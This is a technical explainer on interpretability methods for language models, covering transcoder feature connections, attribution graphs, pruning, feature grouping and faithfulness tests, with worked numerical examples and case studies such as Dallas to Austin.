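$$\underbrace{z_i}_{\text{depends on the prompt}} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{input-invariant}}$$

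Suppose the earlier feature has decoder vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the later one has encoder vector (0.5, 1, 0). The connection is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1. On a prompt where the earlier feature has an activation of 2, it contributes 2.2. On a prompt where its activation is 0, it contributes nothing, but the connection is still 1.1.

A contribution of 2.2 may not be enough to make the later feature fire. If the feature's bias is −3 and it receives no other input, the sum is −0.8, which ReLU sets to zero. The formula divides a feature's input into contributions, and Dunefsky and colleagues apply it to features that are already active, so they can ignore the ReLU.

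With 24,576 transcoder features per layer, GPT-2 small has about 600 million feature connections between any two layers. Nobody can read them all, so researchers start from one feature and look at its largest connections.

Other groups have since used the method. Hosokawa and colleagues used the same two factors to trace circuits in their model of cell data. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) applies transcoder circuits to questions whose answers change over time.

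### Going through an attention head

A feature at one token can also influence a feature at a later token through an attention head. The head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to:

$$\text{attn}_h = \sum_s A_s\, W_{OV}\, x_s$$

The attention score $A_s$ is the weight on token $s$, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from that token and in what form. A feature $i$ that fires at token $s$ therefore contributes

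$$A_s \times z_i \times (e_j^\top\, W_{OV}\, d_i)$$

to feature $j$ at the current token. The last factor again comes from the weights alone. If $W_{OV}$ simply swaps the first two coordinates, the decoder vector from the earlier example arrives as (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the connection through the head is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. With an attention score of 0.5 and an activation of 2, the contribution is 1.0.

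This calculation holds the attention score $A_s$ fixed at its value on the prompt. In the model, features also affect the queries and keys that determine this score, and those effects are nonlinear. The circuit can show what a head carries from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first token.

Layer normalisation needs a similar shortcut. GPT-2 and Pythia rescale the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer reads it. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate by comparing the vector's length before and after rescaling. The constant varies between tokens, so it is another factor that depends on the prompt. But at a given token it scales all the direct contributions to a feature equally, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

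### What a feature responds to

A connection between two features is only informative if we know what at least one of them means. Dunefsky and colleagues get a first clue from what they call a de-embedding. They take the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary:

$$W_E^\top\, e_j$$

Here $W_E$ is the matrix of token embeddings. For GPT-2 small, the result is a list of about 50,000 scores, one for each token's direct effect on the feature. For one feature in layer 0, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature fires on European surnames, mainly Polish ones. The researchers inferred this without running the model on any text.

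De-embeddings work best in layer 0, where features often respond to single tokens. Features in later layers depend more on the output of earlier layers. To interpret one of these, a researcher can find its strongest connections from layer-0 features and read those features' de-embeddings.

### Searching for a circuit

To find a circuit on a particular prompt, Dunefsky and colleagues choose a feature that fires on it and search backwards:

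1. Run the model on the prompt and record all the activations.
2. Compute the contribution to the chosen feature from every earlier transcoder feature at the same token, from every attention head and each token it reads, and from the token's own embedding.
3. Keep only the largest few.
4. Extend each of these by another step in the same way, and again keep only the paths with the largest contributions.
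5. After a set number of rounds, merge the paths into one graph, adding up the contributions of nodes and edges that occur in several paths.

The first feature's contribution to the last feature in a path is its activation multiplied by the strength of each connection along the path. If feature A has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 1.1 to B, and B has a connection of strength 0.5 to C, then A contributes 2 × 1.1 × 0.5 = 1.1 to C through B.

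The search is greedy. At each step it discards whatever looks unimportant and never returns to it, so it can miss an influence spread over many weak paths. It also keeps the contributions with the highest signed values rather than the largest absolute values, so it tends to find what activates a feature and to leave out what suppresses it.

### Reading a feature without seeing the text

Researchers who already know which texts activate a feature may look for a circuit that confirms what they expect. To guard against this, Dunefsky and colleagues did nine blind case studies on randomly chosen features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They could not see the text of any prompt and referred to prompts and tokens only by number, but they could use activations and circuits on those prompts, and anything computed from the weights. Once they had a hypothesis, they looked at the texts to check it.

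The paper's most detailed case study is of feature 355. Of the first 12,800 prompts, 11 activated the feature above 11, and the study used one where it reached 11.91 at token 37. The path search found two layer-0 features at that token whose de-embeddings were all variants of a semicolon. The strongest connections to a layer-6 feature at the same token also came from these two features, so the token was evidently a semicolon.

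The other paths came through attention heads from earlier tokens. A feature at token 31 had an opening parenthesis among its de-embeddings. A layer-6 feature at token 35 had strong connections from two layer-0 features, one for Eastern European surnames and one for English surnames such as "Burnett" and "Hawkins". A feature at token 36 had de-embeddings such as "1973" and "1967". So the hidden text seemed to contain a parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon. On a second prompt, the researchers found another parenthesis and year, along with a feature for words like "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". They guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons in academic citations.

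The guess was right. The first prompt contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the other texts that strongly activated the feature fitted the same pattern. The path search had also found layer-0 features for "P" and "ck", two pieces of the name "Poeck".

Many of the citations had a comma before the year, but the circuits had never included a comma feature. To check whether they should have, the researchers compared "(Leisman, 1976;" with "(Leisman 1976;". Feature 355's activation was 12.48 with the comma and 12.13 without it, so the comma hardly mattered and leaving it out of the circuits was justified. When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs, the activations fell by more than half, to 4.86 and 4.91, but the comma still made little difference.

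A feature for the word "caught" showed a more serious error. In the original model it fired at 19.97 on "He was caught" but only 0.81 on "He caught the ball". With transcoders in place of the earlier MLPs, the values were 16.45 and 9.00, so the transcoders had lost much of the distinction between the two uses of the word. The blind reading of this feature was also slightly wrong, because the researchers had predicted that it would fire on past-tense synonyms of "to catch", but it fired only on "caught".

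The researchers counted five successes, two near-successes and two failures. In most of the studies, a stricter rule barred them from seeing which layer-0 features were active, because those features can reveal much of the hidden text. In one failure, they guessed that a feature fired on biology as a subject of study, but it fired on scientific subjects in general. In the other, they concluded that the feature fired on phrases like "with a total estimated", but it responded to a broader kind of local context. That feature's circuits ran through many attention heads, and the researchers found connections through heads harder to interpret across the studies.

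Five or seven successes out of nine is encouraging, given that the method starts only from numbers. But the same people made and graded the guesses, and one success was a correct prediction that a feature would be largely uninterpretable. All nine features also come from one layer of one small model.

### Greater-than, with features

The second case study returns to the greater-than task. Hanna and colleagues had found a component circuit in which attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence and late MLPs raise the probability of years greater than it. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to look inside the MLP in layer 10.

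The path search on a single prompt agreed with the component circuit. It assigned high contributions to layer-10 features, which received their input through head 1 in layer 9. The researchers then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", where YY stands for two digits, and picked the layer-10 features whose activations varied most.

They used only the weights to find out which years activate these features. For each layer-10 feature, they took the layer-0 features with the strongest connections to it through that attention head and read their de-embeddings. Two-digit numbers were among the top tokens, which is unlikely to be a coincidence because only 100 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

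They also measured how much each feature raises or lowers each token's logit, using direct logit attribution, which is the dot product of the feature's decoder vector with the token's output vector. The three features with the most variable activations each responded to start years in a certain range, raised the logits of later years and lowered those of earlier ones. This suggests that the layer compares years using a few features that each cover part of the century and together favour the years after the start year.

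To test whether this account is simpler than one based on neurons, the researchers ranked the layer's transcoder features and its neurons by how much their activations varied, kept the top $k$ of each, and set the rest to zero. When $k$ was below 24, the features did better on the task than the neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, but even the full transcoder did not recover all of it.

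Performance then dropped sharply when the researchers added the 24th feature, number 5315. This feature raises the logits of all the years by about the same amount, which they suggest might be why it does harm. This explanation is incomplete because their score applies softmax to the year tokens alone, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves softmax unchanged. The harm must come from the remaining differences in how much the feature raises each year's logit, or from its effect on layer 11 and the final rescaling. They also plotted the results without feature 5315, but they knew to exclude it only because they had already seen the drop.

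The comparison has two other weaknesses. Ranking neurons by how much they vary may not pick the ones that matter most for the task, so a better choice might narrow the gap. A feature may also be a combination of a few neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), whose subtitle calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise", describes a circuit in which three neurons help to predict the word "red". One also fires on "transparent", another on colours in general, and the third on similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A transcoder for the same layer has features that fire most strongly only on "red", but about four neurons are enough to reconstruct each feature's decoder vector. These features are easier to understand than any of the neurons, but they aren't new mechanisms, and counting each as one unit makes the circuit look smaller than it is in the original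 model.

### Large connections that don't matter

The strongest connections in the greater-than circuit made sense, but two features can have a large dot product and never fire on the same text, in which case neither influences the other. This can happen because of superposition, where a model packs more features into the residual stream than it has dimensions, so their vectors cannot all be at right angles. For example, if five features have unit vectors spaced evenly around a plane, each has a dot product of about 0.31 with its neighbours, even if the concepts are unrelated.

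Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied these accidental connections, which they call interference weights. They trained a small network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, then trained it again from another model seed. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a second toy model with a more complicated task, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring the small weights would not cleanly separate the two. Olah and colleagues describe this work as very preliminary.

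*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) shows that a strong connection in a trained model's weights can make its predictions worse. Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a transcoder for its MLP, then listed all of the roughly 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to any output token was to "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, this connection can only make the predictions worse. It involves no transcoder features, so a poor dictionary of features can't have caused it.

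Turner and colleagues scored connections in two ways. A connection's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. Its helpfulness is how much the loss would rise without it, so harmful connections score below zero. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but a connection's size alone was a poor guide to whether it helped. One feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, had its largest output connections to Arabic-script tokens. But the largest connections of a feature that responds to Chinese text were sensible and helpful.

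Removing the least effective 70% of all connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. That still leaves tens of millions of connections in a single-layer model. In a random sample, almost half had a positive average helpfulness, so better filtering is unlikely to reduce the number much further. Turner and colleagues think the way to reduce it is to find a better set of units than tokens and transcoder features.

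Both scores take a lot of computation for a large model. Ameisen and colleagues used a filter that takes less, which multiplies each connection by a measure of how strongly its two features fire together. Connections between features that never fire together drop to zero. But the measure comes from a dataset, so the filtered connections are no longer input-invariant, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that they can differ considerably from the original weights. The filter also erases important inhibitory connections, because a feature that reliably prevents another from firing never fires together with it.

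Another option is to prevent the problem during training by allowing each transcoder feature only a few incoming connections. This approach may call for some caution, because according to Turner and colleagues, a replication found that the circuits in language models with mostly zero weights were small and easy to interpret but could be unfaithful to what the model computes.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes WeightLens, which infers a feature's meaning from the weights, and CircuitLens, which also uses the inputs that activated the feature and its effect on the output. Anthropic's researchers avoided most of the problem of reading connections from the weights by studying one prompt at a time. Most features are inactive on a single prompt, so their connections drop out of the calculation, however large they are. Turner and colleagues say this is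 why researchers originally worked with attribution graphs, which trace the influence between active features on one prompt, rather than with the weights of the whole model.

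## Building an attribution graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph from a copy of the model in which transcoders replace the MLP layers. Their method uses much the same logic as the earlier path search by Dunefsky and colleagues, but that search drops weak paths as it goes and leaves transcoder errors out of the circuit. Ameisen and colleagues include the errors in the graph and choose which parts to drop based on their total effect on the output.

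### An exact copy for one prompt

A model with all its MLPs replaced by transcoders often predicts a different token from the original, so an explanation of one may not fit the other. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues close the gap as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns (the weights each head gives to each position) and the numbers by which layer normalisation divides the residual stream.
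2. Replace each MLP layer with its transcoder. Add back an error term, which is the recorded MLP output minus the transcoder's output, as a constant.
3. Keep the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their recorded values.

The result is the local replacement model. On this prompt, all its activations and logits match the original model's exactly, but on any other prompt the recorded constants would be wrong. The match doesn't show that the transcoders are good. Even a transcoder that always output zero would produce it, because the error term would then contain the whole MLP output.

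The only nonlinear step left in this copy is each feature's own activation function. A feature's input therefore splits into a separate contribution from each embedding and earlier feature, as in the path search, and now also from each error term. The feature's pre-activation, its value before the activation function, is

$$h_t = c_t + \sum_s E_{s \to t}$$

where $E_{s \to t}$ is the direct effect of source $s$ on feature $t$, and $c_t$ collects the constants. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to diffusion models, points out that the pre-activation is useful even when the feature is off. If a feature receives 2 from one source and −3 from another, its activation is 0, but the sum shows what suppressed it.

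Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph cannot explain why the heads attend where they do. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, and it correctly chose B. The graph traced this answer to a feature that fires on tokens after the "(B)" of the correct option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step affects the answer by changing where the heads attend.

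### Nodes and edges

The graph has a node for the embedding of each token in the prompt, and one for each feature at each position where it is active. Error nodes hold the error terms, and logit nodes represent the most likely next tokens. Edges run from embedding, feature and error nodes to feature and logit nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges because their values are recorded constants, so a researcher cannot trace an effect back past them.

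Error nodes sometimes block the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled letters, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. Such text is unlike most of a transcoder's training data.

For an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$, the weight is

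$$E_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t} \qquad\qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J_{\ell \to t}\; e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector it uses to write to layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. A feature of a per-layer transcoder writes to only one layer, so its sum has a single term. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ combines all the routes from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to where the target reads. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by $W_{OV}$ and the attention score.

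The feature in the earlier example had an activation of 2, a connection of 1.1 through the residual stream and a connection of 1.0 through a head. Suppose both features are at the same token and the head's attention weight on that token is 0.5. If we ignore normalisation, the edge weight is 2 × (1.1 + 0.5 × 1.0) = 3.2.

Each edge represents a direct effect, which may pass through attention heads but not through other features. An effect that passes through another feature appears as a path of two or more edges.

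The formula changes slightly for other nodes. An embedding or an error node contributes its own vector in place of $a_s d_s$, and a logit node uses its token's output vector in place of $e_t$. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) subtract the average output vector of the whole vocabulary from the token's, so an edge to a logit measures how much a node raises that token's logit compared with the average logit.

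### One backward pass per target

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, finds how one quantity depends on all earlier ones in a single pass backward through the network. To find the edges into a feature, the method starts such a pass with the feature's encoder vector at the point where the feature reads its input. The pass produces a vector at every earlier layer and position. The weight of the edge from a source is the dot product of the vector the source wrote and the vector the pass produced at the same place.

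One pass finds every edge into one target, so the number of passes grows with the number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders have on the order of a hundred active features per token, so a prompt of 20 tokens would need about 2,000 passes. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start from the logits and keep a running estimate of which features influence the logits most. They compute the edges into those features first and stop after a set number of features.

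Hanna and Ameisen limit each graph to the 7,500 most influential features. Building a graph then takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

### Influence and the replacement score

A feature can matter a great deal without having an edge to the logit, because it can act through other features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore count all the paths. They take the absolute value of every edge weight, then divide the weights into each node by their total so that they add up to 1. In the resulting matrix $N$, the entry $N_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the sum over all paths is

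$$M = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $N$ covers paths of one edge, $N^2$ covers paths of two, and so on. The series ends because edges never lead back to an earlier layer.

Take a small graph with one token, two features, one error node and one logit:

| Target | Input | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 from feature A, 1 from the error node | 0.75 and 0.25 |
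| Feature A | 2 from the token, 2 from feature B | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Feature B | 4 from the token | 1 |

Feature A has an influence of 0.75 on the logit, and the error node has 0.25. Feature B acts only through A, so its influence is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The token has no edge to the logit but reaches it by two paths. The path through A alone contributes 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and the path through B and then A contributes 0.75 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.375, so the token's total influence is 0.75.

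Only the token and the error node have no inputs, so all the influence on the logit must start at one of them. The replacement score is the share that starts at the tokens, which is 0.75 here. Zhuo and colleagues define it as the fraction of path influence from the tokens to the logit that passes only through non-error nodes. Taken literally, that would always be 1, since no path from a token can enter an error node, so the total in the fraction must also include paths that start at error nodes. This reading agrees with Ameisen and colleagues, who state that the total influence of the embeddings in the unpruned graph is exactly the replacement score.

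They also use a more lenient completeness score. It averages the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the logit. In the small graph, this share is 0.75 for the logit and 1 for each feature. If the logit has a weight of 1, the completeness score is 0.88.

Completeness and the replacement score differ more when paths are long. Suppose errors supply 10% of the input at every step. Completeness is then 0.9 for a path of any length, but the replacement score is 0.81 after two steps and 0.48 after seven. This helps explain a comparison by Ameisen and colleagues on one prompt from a patent text, where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. On another prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path of seven Copenhagen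 features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1.

Both scores depend on how the calculation treats negative edges. If it uses absolute values, a node that suppresses the predicted token counts as much as one that promotes it. Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative weights to zero. If the error node in the small graph contributed −1 instead of 1, the replacement score would be 0.75 with absolute values and 1 with negative weights set to zero.

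### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning first ranks the nodes by their influence on the logits and keeps the fewest top nodes that together account for a set percentage of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying the share of the target node's input that the edge supplies by the target's influence, and keeps the top edges in the same way, using a second percentage. With Ameisen and colleagues' default settings of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges, pruning typically keeps about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

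In the small graph, the influences add up to 2.125, and 80% of that is 1.7. Feature A and the token together have 1.5, and adding feature B brings the total to 1.875, so pruning keeps these three nodes and removes the error node. The pruned graph looks like a full explanation, although a quarter of the influence on the logit came from a node that nobody can interpret. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues count every pruned node as an error when they score a pruned graph.

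Settings vary between studies. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced how Qwen-3 models store and retrieve facts about a user. They pruned their graphs somewhat differently from Hanna and Ameisen.

| Setting | Hanna and Ameisen | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target logits | Enough to cover 95% of the probability, at most 10 | Up to 5, covering at least 80% |
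| Feature nodes | 7,500 | 4,096 |
| Node influence kept | 80% | 80% |
| Edge influence kept | 98% | 95% |

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler rule that drops every edge whose weight is below a fixed cut-off. This rule does not account for whether the edge's target matters to the output. In the small graph, the edge from the token to feature B has the largest weight, 4, even though B is the less influential of the two features. A cut-off of 3.5 would keep only that edge and leave nothing connected to the logit.

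### Grouping similar features by hand

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and many of its features do nearly the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, and all three had positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers merged the three features into a supernode, a group of nodes that they treat as one.

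To decide which features to group, the researchers look at the texts that activate each feature, the tokens it promotes and its edges in the graph. Features in a group should promote one another and affect later nodes in the same direction. The researchers tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or edges, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

Researchers group features partly because of feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found that each "say during" feature was active on only some of them. These features were less general in larger dictionaries. Two prompts that call for the same word can therefore give graphs with different features, and the graphs look alike only after someone groups those features.

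### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

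In the grouped graph, the two-step route starts with features for Dallas, which promote features for Texas, which in turn promote features that make the model say "Austin". A second path starts at the word "capital", whose features promote a "say a capital" group, and that group also promotes "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence of a shortcut, so the model seems to use both the shortcut and the two-step route.

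They then suppressed one group at a time in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but barely changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give words that were not capitals.

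In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate state, Texas, with California. They first built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and it had the same structure, with a group of California features where the Texas group had been. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland graph, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not explain this answer, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". Similar swaps also worked with some places that are not US states, but these sometimes needed stronger activation.

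Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before they measured the effects, so they could not fit the groups to the results. But they selected the example because it worked, and they estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Swapping a whole group of features also does little to test the individual edges in the graph.

### Choices that change the circuit

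Even with the same model, transcoder and prompt, the choice of target logit can change the circuit. When the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one path in the graph runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, including football. Another runs from Michael Jordan to basketball features, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football". A graph that targets the basketball logit includes both paths. If the target were the difference between the basketball and football logits, as in the indirect object task, much of the first path's effect would cancel out. With several target logits, the method averages a node's influence on them, weighted by each token's probability.

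The pruning threshold has a large effect on size. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for another acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", at four thresholds for node influence:

| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the pruning threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 removes 60% of the nodes. Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph readable. A node missing from a pruned circuit may therefore have been active but just below the cut-off.

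Grouping features involves the most judgement. The published diagrams show the groups the researchers found most interesting and leave out necessary but dull ones, such as features that indicate the prompt is a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score these diagrams for completeness, so the scores for a pruned graph do not apply to the simplified diagram.

### Open tools and automatic grouping

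Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the open library *circuit-tracer* as fellows at Anthropic, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. People can also make graphs on the Neuronpedia website without writing code. Draye and colleagues use the library to compute graphs for the cross-layer transcoders they train, and report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

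Reading the graph is the slow part. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced person. A language model can save time by labeling each feature from the texts that activate it most, as in Draye and colleagues' library. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Human labels can also be wrong. From example texts alone, the researchers thought one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku detected sums ending in 5, but it fired only when the last digits to be added were 6 and 9.

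Birardi and Paulo automate the grouping as well. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original one, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules sort the features by where they activate most strongly. A feature that always activates most strongly on "Texas" goes in the "Texas" group, while a later-layer feature that does so on words like "is" just before "Austin" goes in the "say Austin" group. Because the rules are explicit, a researcher can check why a feature ended up in a group.

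They tested this on the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, for which Neuronpedia has a graph that a person grouped.

| | Automatic | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Features in groups | 458 | 21 |
| Groups | 8 | 5 |
| Completeness | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Replacement score | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Successful swaps to Austin | 40 of 49 | 38 of 49 |

For the last row, they started from prompts about the 49 other states, suppressed the features for the state in the prompt and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. Random features never produced "Austin". The automatic groups score higher on completeness and replacement, but they contain over twenty times as many features as the hand-made groups, which have 21. The hand-made groups made the model answer "Austin" almost as often. This comparison covers only the features for Texas, because the features to suppress came from the automatic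 method in both cases.

Across all pairs of states, the automatic groups changed the answer to the intended capital 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features. A pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked after a search for the right strength, but the random features went through a similar search. The same rules worked less well on some other kinds of fact, redirecting 41.7% of answers about who founded the company behind a product and 18.9% of answers about a painter's first name.

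## Testing whether the graph describes the model

Because of its error terms, the local replacement model always matches the original model's output on its prompt, but the two may reach that output in different ways. Suppose an MLP computes the absolute value of a number, and its training text only produces the inputs 2 and −2. A transcoder that always outputs 2 imitates the MLP perfectly on those inputs, but at an input of 1 the transcoder outputs 2 and the MLP outputs 1. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for the degree to which a replacement uses the same mechanisms as the original. They measure it by changing something inside the model and checking whether the effects match the graph.

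### Changing a feature in the original model

A feature of a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, which makes it awkward to change. If a researcher simply adds a feature's decoder vector at layers 2 and 3, the change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3, so the second addition counts that part twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching:

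1. Choose a feature or group of features, a new activation for it and a range of layers.
2. Take the normal MLP outputs in that range and work out what they would be with the new activation.
3. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values, and hold the attention patterns at their normal values.
4. Let the later layers run as usual, and record how other features and the logits change.

One test used the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph has one path that works out the last digit of the sum and others that estimate its size. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path weakened, the size paths stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. But when they suppressed "ends in 9", the model answered 91, whereas adding 6 to itself would have given 92. The graph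 correctly predicted which path would weaken, but it didn't reliably predict the new answer.

Some successes in such tests are almost automatic. Suppose that in a graph, feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a token. With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of A on B is little more than a product of known vectors, so suppressing A is nearly certain to weaken B. Only the effects on C and the token really test the graph.

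The researchers also allowed themselves some freedom in how they intervened. They usually changed whole groups of features, and chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect. Setting features to zero was often too weak to change the output, so they used negative multiples of the normal activation. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. In the acronym example, reversing the single "say _A" feature had only a minor effect on the output, and they had to set it to −5 times its normal activation to get a clear effect.

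### How well the graphs predict the effects

To test the graphs more systematically, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in turn on 20 prompts. A feature's influence score, which counts all its paths to the output, predicted the change in the output better than its direct edge to the logit did. Both were better predictors than the feature's activation.

They also compared the influence the graph assigned to one feature over another with how much the second feature changed when they ablated the first. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings have the same order and 0 means they are unrelated, so the graphs were fairly good at ranking the effects by size. But the comparison ignored the sign of each effect and used only the ranking of sizes, so a graph could score well and still be wrong about how much one feature changes another, or in which direction.

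A stricter test makes the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compares how their activations change at each later layer. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8, and the squared error was about 0.4 times the squared size of the true change. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would give the same error, so the replacement model gets the size about right at this layer. The errors compounded over further layers. The direction of the change drifted gradually, but its size could become badly wrong, especially with the largest dictionaries.

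Ameisen and colleagues suspect that layer normalisation causes the errors in magnitude. The original model rescales its residual stream after a change, while the local replacement model keeps dividing by the values from before the change. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results. Their error was slightly lower one layer after the change, but it accumulated slightly faster in the largest per-layer transcoders.

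The graphs therefore predict the effects of a change reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. These results are averages over prompts and don't show how often a researcher ends up understanding the model's behaviour on a prompt. The only figure for that is Lindsey and colleagues' estimate that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the insight themselves, so the rate could be quite different for ordinary text or less experienced researchers.

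### Steps that are missing from the graph

On some prompts, such as the scrambled malware request, the decisive step is inside an error node. Better dictionaries could reduce this error, but Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionaries still left a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% in the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million. Larger dictionaries gave more complete graphs, with diminishing returns, but an average improvement may not help with text as unusual as a scrambled request.

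An explanation can also depend on inactive features, which the graph leaves out. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar names. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found this circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, and examining features that were active in at least one of the two. A researcher who doesn't already suspect what is missing may not know which comparison to make, and tens of millions of features are inactive, too many to check one by one.

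### Why a head attended where it did

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also can't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another. For example, when a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" in its first sentence and breaks off after the word "Aunt" in its second, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows that a head copied the name. The more interesting question is why the head attended to "Sally", and the graph doesn't show that.

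Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain a head's choice by splitting its attention score into pairs of features. Before softmax, the score a head gives to a position depends on the product of two residual stream vectors, $x_q$ at the current position (the query side) and $x_k$ at the position the head might attend to (the key side). If each vector is a sum of features, the score is

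$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\,(u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

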